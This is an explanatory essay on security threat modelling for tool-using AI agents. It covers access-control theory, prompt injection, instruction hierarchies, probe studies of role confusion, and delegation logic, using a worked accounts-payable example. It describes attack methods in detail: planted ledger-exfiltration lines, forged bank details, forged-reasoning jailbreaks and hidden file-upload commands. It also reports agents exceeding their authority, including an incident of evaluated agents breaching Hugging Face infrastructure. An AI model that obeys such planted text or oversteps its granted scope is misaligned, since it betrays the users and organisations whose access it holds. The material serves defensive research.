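# Security threat modelling for AI systems in which interpreting inputs grants authority

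## What does it mean for interpretation to grant authority?

Threat modelling is the part of computer security in which engineers work out who might misuse a system, how they might do it, and what would stop them. It grew up around programs whose developers decide in advance what each kind of input may cause. In an AI agent, by contrast, a language model (software that reads and generates text) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as an email account or a payment system. The text it reads comes from many people, including strangers to the person the agent works for, and the agent's next action depends on how the model interprets that text. If the model takes a stranger's sentence for an order, the stranger can use whatever access the agent has.

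### Who may do what

Security engineers already have a vocabulary for describing who may do what on a computer. Most of it dates from the early 1970s, when organisations were starting to share one machine among people with different rights. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline. A reservations clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservations clerk, so that a police request for it reaches the right manager.

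Each clerk is a principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as anything a system grants authorisations to, and therefore "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Principals need not match people one to one. An employee might use one principal for sensitive files and another for everyday work, and a committee might be a single principal that acts only when every member agrees. AI companies use the word more narrowly. Anthropic, for example, applies it to itself, the businesses that build on its models, and end users.

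A permission is a rule that allows one specific operation on one specific resource, such as reading the ledger. Authority is wider, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines it as the scope of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. Here "may" implies a right as well as an ability. A clerk who finds the safe open can take the cash but has no authority to. Authentication means verifying who is making a request, usually with a password or a key, though a bank teller does it by checking a customer's passport. Authorisation means giving a principal the right to do something, which a bank records in its list of people who may sign on an account.

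Lampson's *Protection* (1971) set these relations out in a grid called the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, roughly a set of powers a program runs with, and each column for an object that needs protecting. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object, such as "read" or "write". Later versions usually put users and programs in the rows.

To use an access matrix, a program must be able to tell whose row to consult. Lampson addressed this with an imaginary system in which programs communicate only by messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system itself adds the sender's number, and the sender cannot change it. The receiver can therefore check who is making a request without trusting anything the sender wrote in the message.

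Something must then enforce the matrix. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called that component a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user or program is allowed. Anderson set three requirements for building one:

- Nobody can tamper with it, since a monitor that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
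- It checks every access. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and need the same scrutiny.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no basis for certifying that it works.

Anderson found that the commercial systems of the day fell short on these points. The Honeywell 635 confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but most of its operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

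The reference monitor limits a program to what the user behind it may do, which Anderson said presupposes positive identification of all users at all times. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise wrote that their principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to every object, requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request".

### How an agent turns text into action

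A language model cannot send an email or move money. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and fills in its arguments, such as the amount and account for a payment. Ordinary software around the model receives the call, runs it, and returns the result.

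The software and the model work in a loop. The software sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call. The software runs the operation, adds the result to the earlier messages and sends everything back to the model, which may then make another call. The loop usually ends when the model replies without one. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence in five steps, and adds that the result of a call is typically a string of text, in whatever format the programmer chooses, which the model interprets as needed.

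A model's context is all the text it reads before its next step. When a tool fetches an email or a web page, that text joins the user's request in the context, whoever wrote it. The software usually marks which part is which. Anthropic's design, for example, returns tool results in user-type messages, inside blocks that identify them as results. But the mark identifies the tool that returned the text, not the person who wrote it, so an email tool's results are marked the same way whether the email came from the finance director or a swindler.

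Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide a tool-using AI system into four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that assembles the context, handles identities and passwords, and runs the tool calls. E is the environment in which the calls take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to the system. The harness holds the credentials, so a call goes out with the agent's permissions whatever text led the model to propose it. A payment service, for example, receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but no information about who wrote the text that led to the payment, unless somebody has built in a way to pass it on.

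Products differ in how much information the harness gives the model about the people behind the text. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of four related open-source harnesses that connect agents to chat channels and tools. All four used the sender's identity to decide whether a message could reach the agent, but none then gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of the sender's permissions. IronClaw kept such an identifier internally, but the component that communicates with the model dropped it. SecLawAI passed on a chat number and a first name, which is neither verified nor unique. These findings cover one family of software, and the policy of its best-known member, OpenClaw, limits the threat model to an assistant with a single trusted operator. Even so, the models in these harnesses have to work out who sent a message and what the sender is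 allowed to do, whereas the receiver in Lampson's imaginary system always got the number 6389.

### What the model's reading decides

Interpretation grants authority in the sense that, at each step, the model's reading of its context determines which of the agent's permissions it uses, for whom, and with what arguments. Someone fixes those permissions before the agent starts work. For example, an agent that may both send email and make payments might do either next, in response to its user's request or to a line in a supplier's letter. If it makes a payment, it has to get the account number from somewhere in its context.

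The harness can narrow the choice by refusing certain calls or asking a person to approve them. The claim then applies to whatever those checks leave open.

In an ordinary payments program, reading text has no such role. The program takes the amount from one field and the supplier's number from another, looks the supplier up, and pays. A supplier can write anything in the notes field and the program will only store it, because no code connects the notes to the email system. Attackers sometimes trick such programs into running data as code, but when they succeed, a programmer has made an identifiable mistake and can correct it. An agent, however, is supposed to read the notes and take account of them. Zhou and Zhang locate the difference in control flow, the order in which a program does things: conventional distributed systems fix it in code and keep it separate from untrusted data, while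 agents assemble it as they run, from text that mixes instructions with observations.

Zhou and Zhang use "grant" for an act by which a user delegates part of their own authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. By that definition, a misreading grants nothing, because the access matrix does not change and the stranger who wrote the misleading text gains no entitlement. However, the stranger can now make things happen that previously only the agent and its rightful users could, so the misreading has the effects of a grant that no principal made. Security engineers have long called a program a confused deputy when a less privileged party leads it into misusing its access. A newer term, prompt injection, describes text that gets a model to follow instructions that the text's author had no right to give.

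To attribute authority after an agent has acted, an investigator must establish which principal's instruction the action carried out and whether that principal was entitled to give it. A log showing that the agent had the necessary permission does not establish either.

### Informing, influencing and authorising

Text in an agent's context can inform a decision, influence it or authorise it. Text informs a decision when it supplies a fact that helps the agent make a choice it already has permission to make. It influences a decision when it changes what the agent does, whether or not anyone entitled to direct the agent wanted the change. It authorises a decision when it conveys the instruction or consent of a principal who has the right to give it.

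Text influences an agent when it changes what the agent does, which an experimenter can measure by altering the text and observing the agent's behaviour. Whether the text is authorised depends on who wrote it and what that person may decide, and the words themselves may show neither. A forged order can therefore influence an agent without having any authority, and an agent can overlook a real order that does have authority.

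Zhou and Zhang give an example in which an agent has permission to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory lists the contact as Alice, but a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task. The agent can use the directory to identify the contact, a choice the user left open within the permission. Copying in Bob would require broader permission, and the document's author does not gain the right to broaden it just because the agent retrieved the document.

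Restricting the form of a text does not change this. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow in which a source can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer carries almost no information, but it can still cause confidential data to be released. A "yes" counts as approval only if the source has the right to approve. Documents can have authority as well as people. For example, a company can decide beforehand that instructions in a manager's task list authorise its agent to act, within a bounded set of actions.

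Model developers have written rules for this sorting. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which the model should use to settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The first version, from 2024, included a default, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, that the model should treat instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information and not follow them. The default is sensible, but the model has to apply it while reading, and sorting text into information and orders is itself an act of interpretation.

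### The invoice example

A single imaginary company makes these distinctions easier to test. Its accounts agent reads incoming email, checks invoices against the ledger and pays the ones that a person has approved. The accounts manager is the agent's usual user. The payment tool takes an amount and an account number, and it will accept any account number. Cut down to what matters, the company's access matrix looks like this:

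| | Accounts mailbox | Ledger | Suppliers' bank details on file | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | read, send | read | read, change | approve, hold |
| Accounts manager | read, send | read, write | read, change | approve, hold |
| Accounts agent | read, send | read | read | pay approved invoices, hold |
| Supplier or other outsider | deliver mail | none | none | none |

In the command case, an invoice arrives with an extra line telling the reader to email the full ledger to an outside address. The agent has the permissions to do this because it can read the ledger and send email. A correct system records the amount and the due date and, if a person has approved the bill, pays it. It does not send the ledger, because the supplier may ask the company for money but nobody has given the supplier authority over where the ledger goes. The system should ideally also tell the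 accounts manager about the extra line.

It is tempting to think that the wording gives the order away. A pair of scenarios from Siu and colleagues shows why it may not. A user asks an agent to read a memo and complete the action items in it, and the memo asks for a client's contact list to go to a named colleague. In one version the harness labels the memo as the work of a verified member of staff, and the agent should send the list. In the other the label names an outsider whose identity the harness could not verify, and the agent should refuse. The memo is identical in both, down to the last byte. (The scoring assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent a task, which a real company would have to decide for itself.)

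In the account-number case, a thief sends what looks like a regular supplier's invoice, correct in every detail except for new bank details that belong to the thief. The invoice contains no instructions. A person approves the amount, and the agent has permission to pay approved invoices, so the only thing wrong is one argument of the tool call, the account number. A correct system pays the account on file, or holds the payment until someone has confirmed the change with the supplier through a phone number the company already had. The company can learn from the invoice that somebody claims the supplier has moved banks, but only a principal with the right to change suppliers' details can make the new account the payee. In the matrix, that principal is the manager or the director.

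Looking for suspicious text does little to catch planted data. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, point out that planted instructions differ from genuine records, which do not address the model, while a false account number looks just like a true one. They consider any checker that sees text without a record of who wrote it. If a forger copies the format and usual range of values of genuine records, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the record, they prove that the checker will accept forged values exactly as often as genuine ones. In their tests, leading models summarising an agent's earlier work flagged planted instructions but rarely planted data. They conclude that when the user has left a value to a document, only authenticating the document's source can distinguish the real value from a fake.

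An email can also carry real authority. Suppose the accounts manager has told the agent to pay the week's approved invoices, and the finance director then emails the agent to hold one of the payments. A correct system holds it. To do so properly, it has to establish that the message came from the director and that the director may stop payments. The email's wording and the name at the bottom are not enough to establish either. The same words from an impostor would carry no authority, though a careful system might still pause the payment and ask, since a day's delay usually does little harm.

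This case shows that a system can't solve the command case simply by ignoring every instruction that arrives by email. Doing so would keep the ledger safe, but the system would also pay a bill that the finance director had forbidden. Siu and colleagues guard against the same shortcut in their benchmark by counting a pair of scenarios as passed only when the model acts in one and refuses in the other, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

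The vague-request case involves no attacker. The accounts manager types "clear the backlog" and goes to lunch. Of the sixty invoices waiting, some have approval, some do not, a few look like duplicates, and several are old enough that the company may have settled them another way. The manager might want the agent to pay what is ready, chase the missing approvals, close the stale entries, or do all of these. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the underlying mismatch between access-control mechanisms, which assume structured policies that a machine can check, and the goals people give agents in ordinary language, which may be underspecified or open-ended. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examines whether agents keep within the scope their principal granted when nobody is attacking them and nothing else enforces the limit.

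A correct system pays the invoices that already have approval and show no sign of duplication. It does not treat the manager's phrase as approval for the others, even though the manager has the right to approve them, because asking for a tidy queue is different from agreeing to each bill in it. It lists the remaining invoices, with the reason for holding each one, and asks the manager about them. The system has to work out how much authority the manager meant to hand over, even though there is no doubt about who gave the instruction or whether they had the right to give it.

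## Can a language model tell whose instructions it is reading?

Website programmers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. Suppose the company in the invoice example has a conventional program that looks up suppliers by name. Its database takes commands in a language called SQL, and a careless programmer might build each command by pasting whatever the user typed into a line of SQL. Most users type a name and get a record. An attacker types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then some SQL, which the database runs as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let a stranger read or change the whole database.

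Programmers prevent it with a parameterised query. They write the command in advance and leave a placeholder for the name:

`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The database determines what this command does before it processes any name. The name arrives separately, and the database only compares it with the names on file. If an attacker sends SQL, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none, so the programmer does not have to predict what attackers will type.

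A parameterised query ensures that a database treats an input as a value and does not execute it as part of a command, but it does not check that the value is correct. The database will still store a thief's account number in a field meant for a supplier's.

### Why a context has no placeholder

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs the same computation over all of them to predict the next one. The harness can mark where an email begins and ends, but the markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, contrast this with SQL injection, which works only if the attacker's punctuation exactly fits the database's grammar, whereas a model interprets structure approximately. In their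 tests, models sometimes treated part of a document's text as a boundary between records, though an ordinary parser would not have.

Language-theoretic security, which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed around 2010, explains the difficulty in general terms. It treats every input format as a language and the code that handles the input as a machine that the input drives, so the sender partly controls which steps the program takes. The practical advice is to make the input language so simple that a small parser can decide whether an input is valid before the program does anything else with it. A parameterised query follows this advice, since the sender controls one value and no part of the command. An agent that reads ordinary English cannot follow it, because no grammar separates valid invoices from invalid ones, and a supplier's words can influence which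 tool call the agent makes next.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. The fixes for SQL injection enforce a distinction between commands and data that the database engine already makes. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so defences such as training it to ignore commands in documents try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but they can only make attacks on a language model less likely to succeed and less damaging, mainly through safeguards outside the model. A language model may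 be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument shows that nothing in the design of a language model enforces the distinction. It does not show that a model cannot learn it, since the markers are there in the sequence and a model could in principle learn to rely on them. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to close that gap with a proof. They consider how accurately anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

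P = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap, so the error is zero only when TV is 1. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that selects tool calls, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding the same content. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its tool decisions will stay the same when an attacker merely re-encodes an input.

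If TV were 0.98, the error rate would be 1%, so the theorem allows for a model that is nearly always right. The overlap is easy to prove only for single words out of context, because a word like "the" starts from the same representation wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for the representations that the model computes after taking in the surrounding text. They also exempt systems that are built to keep the sources apart, including models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls may run. Measurements are therefore needed to show how badly ordinary models confuse their sources.

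### Ranking instructions by channel

Developers have tried to train models to tell whose instructions they are reading. The harness divides a chat model's context with role tags, special tokens that label each stretch of text as coming from the system (whoever set the model up), the user, a tool or the model itself. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of these roles that a model learns to apply when instructions conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI later added a level for application developers between the system and the user.

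Guo and colleagues define the rule exactly. Begin with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go through the roles from the highest to the lowest. The instructions in role *i* pick out a set of acceptable responses, Cᵢ. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise, which means that the model ignores the lower-ranking instruction

Suppose a system message forbids the accounts agent to send the ledger outside the company, and an invoice contains an instruction to send it out. The agent cannot follow both, so it ignores the instruction in the invoice. But if the system message doesn't forbid sending the ledger, the two don't conflict, and under the rule as written the agent would comply with the invoice. OpenAI's Model Spec covers this gap with the default described earlier, which treats instructions in tool outputs only as information.

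The hierarchy also ranks messages by the channel they arrive through, regardless of who sent them. Since every email reaches the accounts agent as a tool result, even the finance director's emails rank lowest.

Training on the hierarchy makes models harder to mislead. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks in which a high-ranking message set a rule, such as never outputting a certain word. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make it break the rule, and a short program checked whether it did. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Paid testers who could refine their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained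 one.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) opens with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as authorisation to override the security rules in their system messages. Chen and colleagues found that existing training sets lacked conflicts in which two messages set competing goals. They built 9,544 examples in which each message asks the model to process the other. In one, the system message asks the model to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, while the user's message asks it to swap the capitals and small letters in the system message. To get this right, the model has to treat the lower-ranking user message as text to process, even though it is phrased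 as an order.

Chen and colleagues scored each model by dividing its performance on tasks with a conflict by its performance on the same tasks without one. Training on these examples raised the average score by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, two small open models, on benchmarks with quite different tasks. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the retrained models.

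### How models register who is speaking

A model that resists an attack may be responding to the role tag, or it may have been trained on similar attacks. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to new kinds of attack. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines models' internals to find out which explanation is right.

Ye and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of the text from the numbers a model computes internally for each token. To train the probes, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different tags in turn, for system messages, user messages, the model's private reasoning, its answers and tool output. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In real conversations, text inside user tags also sounds like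 a user, and a probe could have learned either feature. For any token, a trained probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness".

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to text whose style did not match its tag. In four open models, they put messages written by real users inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, although it should have fallen to almost zero if the tags determined how the models represented the text. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. In a smaller case study, text in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. The probes responded to style even though they had been trained only to distinguish tags. Ye and colleagues infer that the models represent "tagged as a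 user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that the representation follows style when the two conflict.

Two experiments connect this confusion to successful attacks. In one, the attacker accompanied a harmful request with forged reasoning that imitated the style of the target model's own reasoning. The forgery worked about as often with absurd arguments (60%) as with plausible ones (63%), so the quality of the argument mattered little. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep each argument but remove the target's habits of phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

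The other experiment tested an agent that had to summarise a web page in which Ye and colleagues had hidden a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which falsely attributed the command to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, they measured the command's Userness before the agent responded and grouped the attempts by that measurement. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

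The rewriting experiment is the stronger evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed the style but not the argument. In the agent experiment, wording that raised Userness may also have made the command more effective in some other way, although the relationship held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed. Security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes their description of role tags as "a formatting trick that became the security architecture".

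Tags can still help some models distinguish their own messages from others'. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text under different tags in 25 open models, so that differences in style could not affect the result. In 13 of them, the internal representations clearly distinguished the model's own messages from everyone else's. Seven of those 13 also answered correctly when asked whether they had written a message.

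The distinction between one outside party and another was much fainter. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the model's own message and a user's message kept 99% of its size from the start of the message to the end, while the difference between a user's message and a system message shrank by half. The fainter distinction is the important one for deciding who may give orders, because the user, the company and the stranger are all outside parties. Li and colleagues did not test tool tags.

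### Signals that an attack is working

A monitor could stop an attack if the model's internal state reveals confusion before the model acts. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of reading such signals in two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 documents containing planted instructions and 1,000 harmless ones, and recorded which attacks the model followed. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

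| Method | What it reads | Qwen: attack succeeded | Qwen: attack failed | Gemma: attack succeeded | Gemma: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
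| Role probe, adapted | how far outside text registers as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | signs of an injection, just before the response | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. A blatant injection is easy to detect and easy for the model to resist, so a detector can score highly by flagging attacks that would have done no harm. The other three detectors were better at detecting attacks that succeeded, and the role probe's results fit Ye and colleagues' account. But the probe was an adaptation of their method that measured resemblance to system messages instead of Userness, and Attention Tracker separated successful attacks better than the probe did on both models.

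Evidence also suggests that perception is only part of the problem. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 steps at which an agent had read an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to guard against it, so better role perception would not have helped.

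### Building the separation into the model

Some newer designs label each token with its source, so the model does not have to infer it from tags or style. The harness already has a record of which text came from a tool, and an outsider cannot change the label through the wording of that text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies the label to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. It rotates the embedding of every token labelled as data by a fixed 90 degrees. The word "pay" in an email then has a different initial representation from "pay" in a user's request.

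ASIDE was tested by placing a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data part. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ASIDE raised this score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, although the training included no attacks.

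In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) intervene later, in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Each of a model's many attention heads assigns its own weights to those earlier tokens. The researchers give every head learned gates between 0 and 1, which multiply its weights for trusted and untrusted tokens before the head rescales them to add up to one. If a head would have split its attention equally between the user's request and a planted command, a gate of 1 on trusted text and 0.1 on untrusted text changes the split to about 91% and 9%. Other heads can keep their gates for untrusted text near 1, so the model can still read the document containing the command.

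The gates held up better against attack than fine-tuning did. The strongest of a set of attack programs trained by trial and error succeeded 97% of the time against the open model GPT-OSS-20B and 85% against a version with SecAlign, a leading defence based on fine-tuning. With the gates, the highest success rate was 10%. Shilov and colleagues also applied Ye and colleagues' role probes to the gated model. The probes identified tool output much more accurately, and planted commands had lower Userness. The confusion in current models is therefore not inherent to language models.

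Separation also makes models worse at some tasks. When Shilov and colleagues tried ASIDE on agent tasks, the models almost entirely lost the ability to make usable tool calls. Their own gates cut Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which some outside instructions are helpful, from 33.7% to 18.3% with no attack present. When GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any injections it found, it flagged 11% of the injections without the gates and 3% with them. In the command case, a correct system ignores the extra line in the invoice and tells the accounts manager about it, so the gates help with the first task but hinder the second.

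They also never block untrusted text completely, so it keeps some influence on what the model does next, and the theorem from Pant and colleagues still applies. The theorem would not apply to a complete barrier, but the accounts agent could not work behind one because it has to get the amount of each payment from the invoice.

### What perfect role perception would settle

If a model always correctly identified which channel each piece of text came through, that would be nearly enough in the command case. The agent would recognise the line asking for the ledger as part of a tool result and treat it as information. However, some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, and note that their method does not decide which sources to trust or what the user has authorised.

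Perceiving roles perfectly would do little for the genuine-email case, because the model would correctly assign the same role to the director's message and an impostor's. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email is clearly not from the user, but the agent still has to determine whether the head of department approved the refund. It will ignore genuine approvals if it disregards all such statements, and act on false ones if it accepts them all.

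Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant had prior authorisation to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two widely used injection detectors, which see only the email, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC at telling the versions apart, which is close to guessing. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authorisation. The version trained with SecAlign to ignore instructions in data went beyond the user's request even more often, replying to 88%.

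In the vague-request case there is no source to confuse, since "clear the backlog" really does come from the user.

The account-number case contains no order for the agent to disobey. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar example, which it calls parameter manipulation. A user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and an attacker plants a false correction to the total. The agent chooses the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount. Choi and colleagues found that defences aimed at planted instructions often miss attacks of this kind, because the agent is still doing the user's task. Against agents with leading defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while planted data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

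Many of the attacks that Choi and colleagues studied disguise an outsider's text as something the tool itself supplied, such as the name of a message's sender. A model that could trace every field to its true source would resist these attacks. The thief's invoice works without this disguise, because the new account number appears where an invoice normally gives one. A model with perfect role perception would recognize the number as text from an invoice, and could still copy it into the payment.

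## What would it take to establish who authorised an action?

Computer scientists faced a simpler version of this question when they began networking computers. For example, a user at a workstation might want to delete a file on a remote server. The server receives only the workstation's report of what the user wants. In the invoice example, the accounts agent corresponds to the workstation and the payment service to the server.

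*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out a logic for deciding whether to grant a request. Anyone who applies it has to write down every assumption: which key belongs to whom, who has delegated to whom, and whom the server trusts about what.

### Speaking, quoting and delegating

The logic needs only a few expressions. In the table, A and B are principals, and s and t are statements, which may be requests such as "delete this file".

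| Expression | Meaning | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| A says s | A has made the statement s | If A says s, and A says that s implies t, then A says t |
| A controls s | The system trusts A about s | If A says s, then s |
| A speaks for B | A's statements count as B's | If A says s, then B says s |
| B quoting A | B reports a statement by A | B quoting A says s exactly when B says that A says s |
| B for A | B reports a statement by A, and A has delegated to B | If B quoting A says s, and A has delegated to B, then B for A says s |

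"Speaks for" is mostly useful for keys. A signing key speaks for its owner, so a message signed with the manager's key counts as the manager's statement. The manager could also declare that the agent speaks for the manager, but then everything the agent said would count as the manager's statement. Quoting is more cautious because it keeps both the agent's name and the manager's, and the server can decide what that pair may do.

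Suppose the company requires signed requests for payments. Let r be the request "pay £900 for invoice 210 to the supplier's account on file". The payment service can reason as follows:

1. The agent's key says that the manager says r. (The service has received this message and checked the signature.)
2. The agent's key speaks for the agent. (A registry that the service trusts has certified this.)
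3. The agent says that the manager says r. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. The agent quoting the manager says r. (This restates 3.)
5. The manager has delegated to the agent. (The service has checked a certificate signed by the manager.)
6. The agent for the manager says r. (This follows from 4 and 5.)
7. The agent for the manager controls r. (The company put this entry on the service's access list.)
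8. Therefore r, and the service pays.

Without the certificate, the reasoning stops at line 4. The service can establish that the agent attributes the request to the manager, but not that the manager gave the agent this job. A company could still put "the agent quoting the manager" on its access list, though Abadi and colleagues consider that scheme unsatisfactory in general.

"The manager says r" appears only inside the agent's report, and no rule extracts it. The certificate shows that the manager chose the agent, not that the manager asked for this payment. The service pays because in line 7 the company decided to trust the agent to report the manager's wishes correctly.

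A workstation in 1993 reported a user's wishes largely by passing on typed commands. An agent has to infer those wishes from its context. If the model mistakes the extra line in a supplier's invoice for something the manager wants, the harness may sign a statement that the manager wants the ledger sent out. Every later step is then valid, even though the first report was false. The model is therefore part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Anderson wanted the component that checks access to be small enough to analyse completely, and nobody can completely analyse a large language model.

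In the vague-request case, the manager did say "clear the backlog". To derive "the manager says to pay invoice 37" from that, the first rule in the table requires another premise, that the manager says clearing the backlog implies paying invoice 37. The manager never said that, so an agent that pays the invoice has supplied the premise itself.

In the genuine-email case, if the finance director signs the email, the payment service can check the signature without relying on the agent's report. But the signature covers an English sentence, such as "please hold the Hartley payment", and something still has to translate that sentence into an operation on a particular invoice.

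### A valid signature on a false claim

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates relaying an approval, granting it and acting on it in systems where agents pass messages to one another. In its example, nobody has approved a $100 expense, but one agent may relay a message saying that it was approved. Other agents may have the right to sign the approval, and another may ask the payment tool to pay. The tool checks that the signatures are genuine, recent and for this exact payment, and that enough of the right principals have signed.

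Zhu and colleagues gave agents invalid proofs of approval. Two models, Nemotron and Llama, requested the payment or other protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The tool carried out none of these requests, as its fixed check guarantees. But when the researchers simulated an attacker taking over signers, a false claim with enough valid signatures could pass, because the tool cannot independently check whether the claim is true.

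One measure of the protection is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim. That number is one if a single signature is enough and two if the rule requires any two of three signers. The measure assumes that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims. An agent that signs whatever it concludes from its reading breaks this assumption even if nobody has stolen its key. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may also make the same mistake, so requiring both signatures could add much less protection than this measure indicates.

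Signs of authority also did not help the models themselves tell true claims from false ones. Claude and Nemotron models chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when Zhu and colleagues presented a false claim as coming from an authenticated delegate. The increase was similar for true claims.

### Four conditions for a secure action

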